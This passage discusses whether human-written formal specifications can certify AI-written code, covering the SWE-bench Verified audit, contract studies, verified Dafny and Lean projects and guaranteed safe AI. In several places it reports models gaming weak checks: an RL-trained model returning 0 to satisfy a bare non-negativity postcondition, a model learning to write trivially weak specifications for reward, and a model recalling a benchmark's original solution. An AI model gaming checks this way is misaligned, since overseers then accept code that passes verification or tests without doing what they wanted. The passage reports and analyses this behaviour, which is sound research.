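Most of the faults described so far let wrong code pass, but a specification can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found many such cases. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests, which are taken from the change that solved the original problem.

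OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which it selected because models often failed them. Its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's summary states that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
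| Tests require particular details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The body of the audit describes the 59.4% slightly more broadly, as faults in the tests, the problem description or both. Tests for unmentioned features could count as either kind of fault, since a fuller description would have made them fair.

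In one problem, the task was to add support for reading type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers had created in their solution. The description never mentioned that name, so a model could solve the problem correctly and still fail by naming its function something else. In another problem, the original developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

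Because of how OpenAI chose the problems, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. o3 presumably solved the other 362 consistently, so their tests are less likely to reject correct code, though they might accept wrong code. OpenAI has an interest in showing that some of its models' failures are not the models' fault, but it published enough detail about several problems for others to check them.

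People had already reviewed these tests for this kind of fault. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. The tests probably looked reasonable beside the original solution, which had the function names and features they required. A reviewer would have had to imagine a different correct solution to see the fault, much as someone judging a weak postcondition has to imagine a wrong result that satisfies it.

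Overly strict tests can also reward a model for recalling the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework the problem came from.

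## Whether past contracts predict specifications for AI output

Few studies have watched people specify AI-written code, so a prediction about what they will write has to rely partly on the older studies of contracts. The argument from those studies has three premises:

1. Experts who specify AI output will write much as the programmers in those studies did.
2. The causes that kept contracts simple will persist when a model writes the code.
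3. A partial specification accepts many wrong programs that nothing else catches.

If all three premises are true, the specifications people write will be too weak to certify AI-written code. Certifying a program here means accepting it because it meets its specification, without reading it. Some advocates want this. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, looks forward to developers ignoring AI-generated code as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although human-written specifications could still be too weak for some other reason.

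### Contracts for debugging and contracts for acceptance

Many programmers in the contract studies wanted to catch slips in their own code. They already knew what a routine should compute, and a colleague who wasn't sure could read the body. But when someone writes a postcondition for code they don't plan to read, the postcondition may be the only precise statement of what the code must do.

Different clauses are worth writing when a model writes the code. Schiller and colleagues classed `this.fld == arg` as repetitive because it restates a line of the code. If a person writes that clause and a model writes the line, the clause becomes a real check because the two come from different sources. Earlier programmers had good reason to leave out some of the clauses that would now be most useful, so their omissions are weak evidence about what people will write when they use a contract to decide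 whether to accept a program.

Contracts for verified code do look different. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a Dafny method that searches an array for a number and returns a position. Its postcondition has three clauses:

1. The position is at least 0 and at most the length of the array.
2. If the position is less than the length, the element there is the number.
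3. No element before the position is the number.

The first clause is a range check, and many C# contracts would have included only that. A method that always returned the array's length, which means "not found", would satisfy the first two clauses whatever the array held. The third clause rules this out whenever the number is in the array. Together the clauses allow only one answer, the number's first position, or the array's length if the number isn't there. The third clause also needs a quantifier, which programmers in Eiffel, C# and Java hardly ever used.

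People who write specifications for acceptance still leave gaps, as the errors in the vericoding, CLEVER and IronFleet specifications showed. These gaps are serious if a specification is supposed to replace review, but they are much smaller than those in the C# projects, where most clauses checked only that data existed. The contract studies are therefore a better guide to whether people will leave gaps than to how large the gaps will be.

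How completely programmers specify their code seems to depend more on their purpose than on their expertise. The seL4 and Cedar teams wrote complete or nearly complete specifications because they needed them for proofs. The developers of Boogie and Dafny were just as capable of writing such specifications, but mostly wrote weak postconditions on their own tools' code. A specialist whose job is to specify AI output would probably behave more like the seL4 and Cedar teams.

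Most people who specify AI output may not be specialists, however. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the developer's role as having shifted from author to supervisor, and sometimes to passive consumer of code that nobody reads. Such people may know less about the code than the programmers in the contract studies did, and no more about logic. They also may not have decided what they want. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, a practitioner at the software verification company recalls asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour. A typical answer was that they hadn't thought about that situation. This is anecdotal, but it comes from long experience with clients interested enough in formal methods to hire a specialist firm.

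### Cheaper proofs and drafted clauses

Schiller and colleagues concluded that programmers write simple contracts mainly because of the effort involved, the limitations of tools and a lack of training. AI could reduce all three. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would have prevented them. If models write the proofs, someone who adds a strong postcondition gets a guarantee for every input without having to supply the loop invariants. Writing the specification already took less work than writing the proof, as the seL4 project showed.

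Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, at least for small programs. Ma and colleagues gave a model a fixed specification and had it write the code and the annotations that the verifier needs. They trained it with a reward for each part of the proof that succeeded, plus a large bonus for a complete proof. On programs from DafnyBench that it hadn't seen in training, the share of tasks it solved rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

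On SWE-Proof, which is based on the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. In these tasks the model writes and proves a separate, simplified Python program that captures the behaviour the real project should have, so the proof doesn't establish that the real project works. When the model also had to change the real project, its changes passed the project's own tests for 72.5% of the problems. Some of the failures may come from flaws in the tests, given what OpenAI's audit found.

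Proving code correct is still hard in some settings. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that when researchers prompted models to supply the specifications missing from programs for VeriFast, another static verifier, only 31.4% of the attempts verified. The paper also mentions that verifying an authorization engine at Amazon Web Services took four person-years of expert work.

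People would probably write more postconditions if they benefited more from them. The two C# developers who could insert contracts with one click still chose mostly null checks, but neither used a static checker, so a strong postcondition would have been of little use to them. Their choices don't show what they would have done if a checker could have proved that their code met the postcondition.

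Models can also draft the clauses, and their drafts are sometimes useful where programmers wrote none. Lahiri reports that model-drafted postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a benchmark of real bugs from large Java projects. Some of these had been missed by Daikon's conditions.

The quality of a drafted specification depends partly on what the model is given. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compares specifications drafted from correct code with those drafted from a written requirement and the function's signature (its name, arguments and types). From the code alone, GPT-5.5 produced a specification that verified for 183 of 500 programs (36.6%). From the requirement and signature, it did so for 10.4%. A proof also needs details that only the code contains, such as loop conditions and memory accesses, so the lower rate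 doesn't mean that the model misunderstood nine requirements out of ten.

Still, the results give developers a reason to draft specifications from the code, which is risky when a model wrote it. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns that specifications extracted from code may inherit its bugs. For example, a specification drafted from the faulty `merge_right` could require the wrong answer, "funold".

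A model can also draft a specification that is easier to prove but less useful to the user. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how a model rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language he helped build. The model proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, but only for inputs smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. De Moura says the model chose this limit to complete the proof and that a human engineer would probably remove it. The limit is easy to spot in a short theorem, but someone has to look for it, because the proof is valid with or without it. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model rewarded for writing specifications that a verifier accepted learned to write weak ones that passed trivially.

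Somebody therefore has to judge whether a draft describes what they wanted. Lahiri argues that only the user can, and he considers this the main bottleneck. Kleppmann accepts that meaning can get lost when a model translates a request into formal language, but calls this a "manageable risk". The experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues supports Lahiri, since programmers recognized incorrect postconditions only about half the time.

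People may do better judging examples than formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that uses a model to write several versions of the code and then shows the user tests on which the versions disagree. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it might show a test in which `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` give `[2,2]`. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the versions that repeat elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

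That is a large improvement, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. The method also depends on disagreement between the versions, so if they all reflect the same misreading of the request, the tool won't ask the question that would reveal it.

Examples can also expose a weak specification directly. Suppose a test deposits 50 into an account holding 100 and asserts that the balance is now 150. If the only postcondition is `balance >= old balance`, a static verifier can't prove this assertion even when the code is right, so the failed proof shows that the postcondition is too weak.

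*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a drafted postcondition that allowed any result below −1. The code verified, but the test assertions failed. When the researchers also used tests that should fail to verify, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four programs that had an overly weak precondition or an overly strong postcondition.

AI therefore removes much of the labour that kept contracts simple. People must still know the right answer and recognize a formula that describes it. Examples make the second task easier, but some difficulty remains because test cases check a specification only for the inputs that someone thought to include.

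### Errors that a partial specification lets through

Developers rarely depend on contracts alone. Compilers reject some mistakes, tests catch others, and reviewers may notice more. Two partial checks can also cover each other's gaps, as in the zlib project. The theorem there doesn't specify the compressed format, so it would hold even if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged. The data would then be no smaller, and other programs couldn't read it. But the new version also passed zlib's existing tests, which such functions would presumably fail.

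These other checks may be less effective for AI-written code. Type systems mostly catch the same kinds of errors as simple contracts, such as missing data, so they do little about the errors those contracts miss. Tests are more useful, but de Moura points out that they don't catch a wrong assumption they share with the code, which can happen when the same model writes both. Review is also becoming less common, as he and Lahiri both observe, and certification would eliminate it.

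Another difference is that the person writing the specification no longer writes the code. The programmer who wrote the two-clause postcondition for `merge_right` also wrote the code and knew what the merged list should look like, so the contract only had to catch mistakes. If a person leaves something out of a specification for a model, the model has to get it from the rest of the request or the existing code, or else guess.

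Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from `[1,2,3,2,4]`. One user wants `[1,2,3,4]`, which keeps one copy of each number, and another wants `[1,3,4]`, which drops any number that appeared twice. A plausible postcondition, that no number may appear twice in the result, accepts both answers. A programmer who wanted the second answer would probably have written code for it even with that weak postcondition. A model given only the request and the postcondition could write code for either answer, and Lahiri says it typically writes code for the first.

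This difference is easy to exaggerate. A model asked to write `deposit` will almost certainly add the amount to the balance, whatever the postcondition, because the name and many existing programs indicate what to do. Guessing is more of a problem when a project has its own rules, such as an unusual way of rounding interest. Knowing the intent isn't enough to prevent bugs either. The `merge_right` programmer presumably knew it and still got one case wrong.

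The EiffelBase experiment shows how much a partial specification can miss. Testing exposed 110 real faults, and 62 of them (56%) were found only with the stronger contracts. These faults had remained despite the library's type checker, maintainers and two decades of users, though users may have come across some without reporting them.

The 56% is not an estimate for AI-written code. People wrote the library by hand and had already fixed the faults they noticed, so the remaining ones were probably harder to find than those in new code. Models may also make different mistakes from people. The 110 faults are only those that random testing exposed with one set of contracts or the other, so the total excludes any that testing missed with both. The ordinary contracts were also the kind people write day to day, and people might write better ones if acceptance of the code depended on them.

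The percentage is also a share of faults, not of programs. Suppose contracts missed 56% of the faulty routines a model wrote. If ten routines in every thousand were faulty, about six would get through, but if 100 were faulty, 56 would. The EiffelBase experiment can't show which fault rate is closer to the truth.

A system trained against a check may find the gaps in it far more often than an ordinary programmer would. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on Dafny tasks with a reward that depended mainly on whether its code verified. The average reward on separate validation tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan read the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that some of the success came from weak specifications. In one task, about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result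 not be negative, so the model returned 0. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from such answers. Ma and colleagues' safeguard rejects any program that alters its specification, but it wouldn't have caught this answer because the specification was unchanged. Training can steer a model towards whatever wrong answers its specification accepts, whereas the EiffelBase faults were accidents.

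### Software without a complete specification

So far the argument has assumed that a complete specification exists and that people fail to write it. A Galois article rejects this assumption for most software. It argues that useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically simple, easy to reason about, confined to a clear boundary, widely agreed on and stable when the system changes. Specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description, but those for most other systems don't.

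The main example is the PDF document format, which has an official standard and many working programs that read it. Users blame the program when a document won't open, so every program tries to repair documents that break the standard, and each does so slightly differently. The researchers couldn't say whether most of the documents in one large collection were good or bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF. The author says the result neither matches what real programs do nor defines what they ought to do.

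If proofs become easy to produce, the author expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." *The Specification Spectrum* makes a similar point, which it calls "specification inversion": someone must write a flawless and comprehensive specification of an AI-generated system before anyone can prove it completely correct. On this view, the contract studies are too optimistic a guide, because data structures are among the easier things to specify.

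De Moura is much more hopeful. He expects specification to become the core of engineering. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. A user and an AI model write this program together, then the model writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. Cedar's Lean model was already a specification of this kind.

A simple program that defines the intended behavior is a complete specification, and developers can write one with ordinary programming skill, without quantifiers or frame conditions. This may be the best reason to doubt that past contracts predict future specifications. If developers adopt this approach, the number of null checks in old C# contracts will be a poor guide to how well they will specify AI output. They will still have to decide what the simple program should do, including details such as the unit for measuring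 text length, which Cedar's developers had never chosen.

When a model translates an existing program into another language, the old program can serve as the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses translation from C to Rust as an example and would require the new program to behave like the old one. It notes that this requirement can be complicated to define when the two programs have very different structures. The requirement would also preserve the old program's bugs, so an exact translation of `merge_right` would still produce "funold".

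De Moura and Galois mostly agree about where verification should start. De Moura also lists cryptography, parsers and compilers, along with data structures and storage engines. They disagree about how much other software can be verified. De Moura thinks almost any project where bugs are expensive would benefit, while Galois expects unclear requirements to be an obstacle. The zlib project doesn't settle this disagreement because its format has a clear written standard, which de Moura acknowledges makes it simpler than a database or a distributed system.

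Dalrymple and colleagues apply specifications to AI systems themselves. In their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, a verifier shows that a system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of how the system affects the world. They rank ways of obtaining the specification on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write a specification by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize. At level 5, AI writes the parts of the specification and people check them all. A level 7 specification would capture everything people might want in every situation.

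They recognize that the task gets harder as systems become more general. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, someone would have to define harm and model the advice's effects on the world. They also warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a capable system optimizes for it, and Tan's cowbell task is a small example of why.

They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalize what a system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates give different results, much as TiCoder does for code. This could make review easier, but somebody would still have to decide which result was right.

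*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes a more limited version of the idea, turning some of what a model has learned into formally verified code. It compares this to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognizes their mother the way they do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker broadly supports using AI to build verified software but says it can't replace work on AI safety, partly because verified tools wouldn't be competitive with generally capable AI.

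A specification can be useful without being complete, as long as nobody claims it covers more than it does. Galois cites Rust's borrow checker, which guarantees that a program has no memory errors but not that it does what its user wants. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with similarly narrow guarantees, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials or a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. A partial specification could be enough to certify such a property even if the rest of the program had faults. Its writer would have to choose the property that matters and state it exactly, but most of the clauses in the contract studies only check that some data exists.
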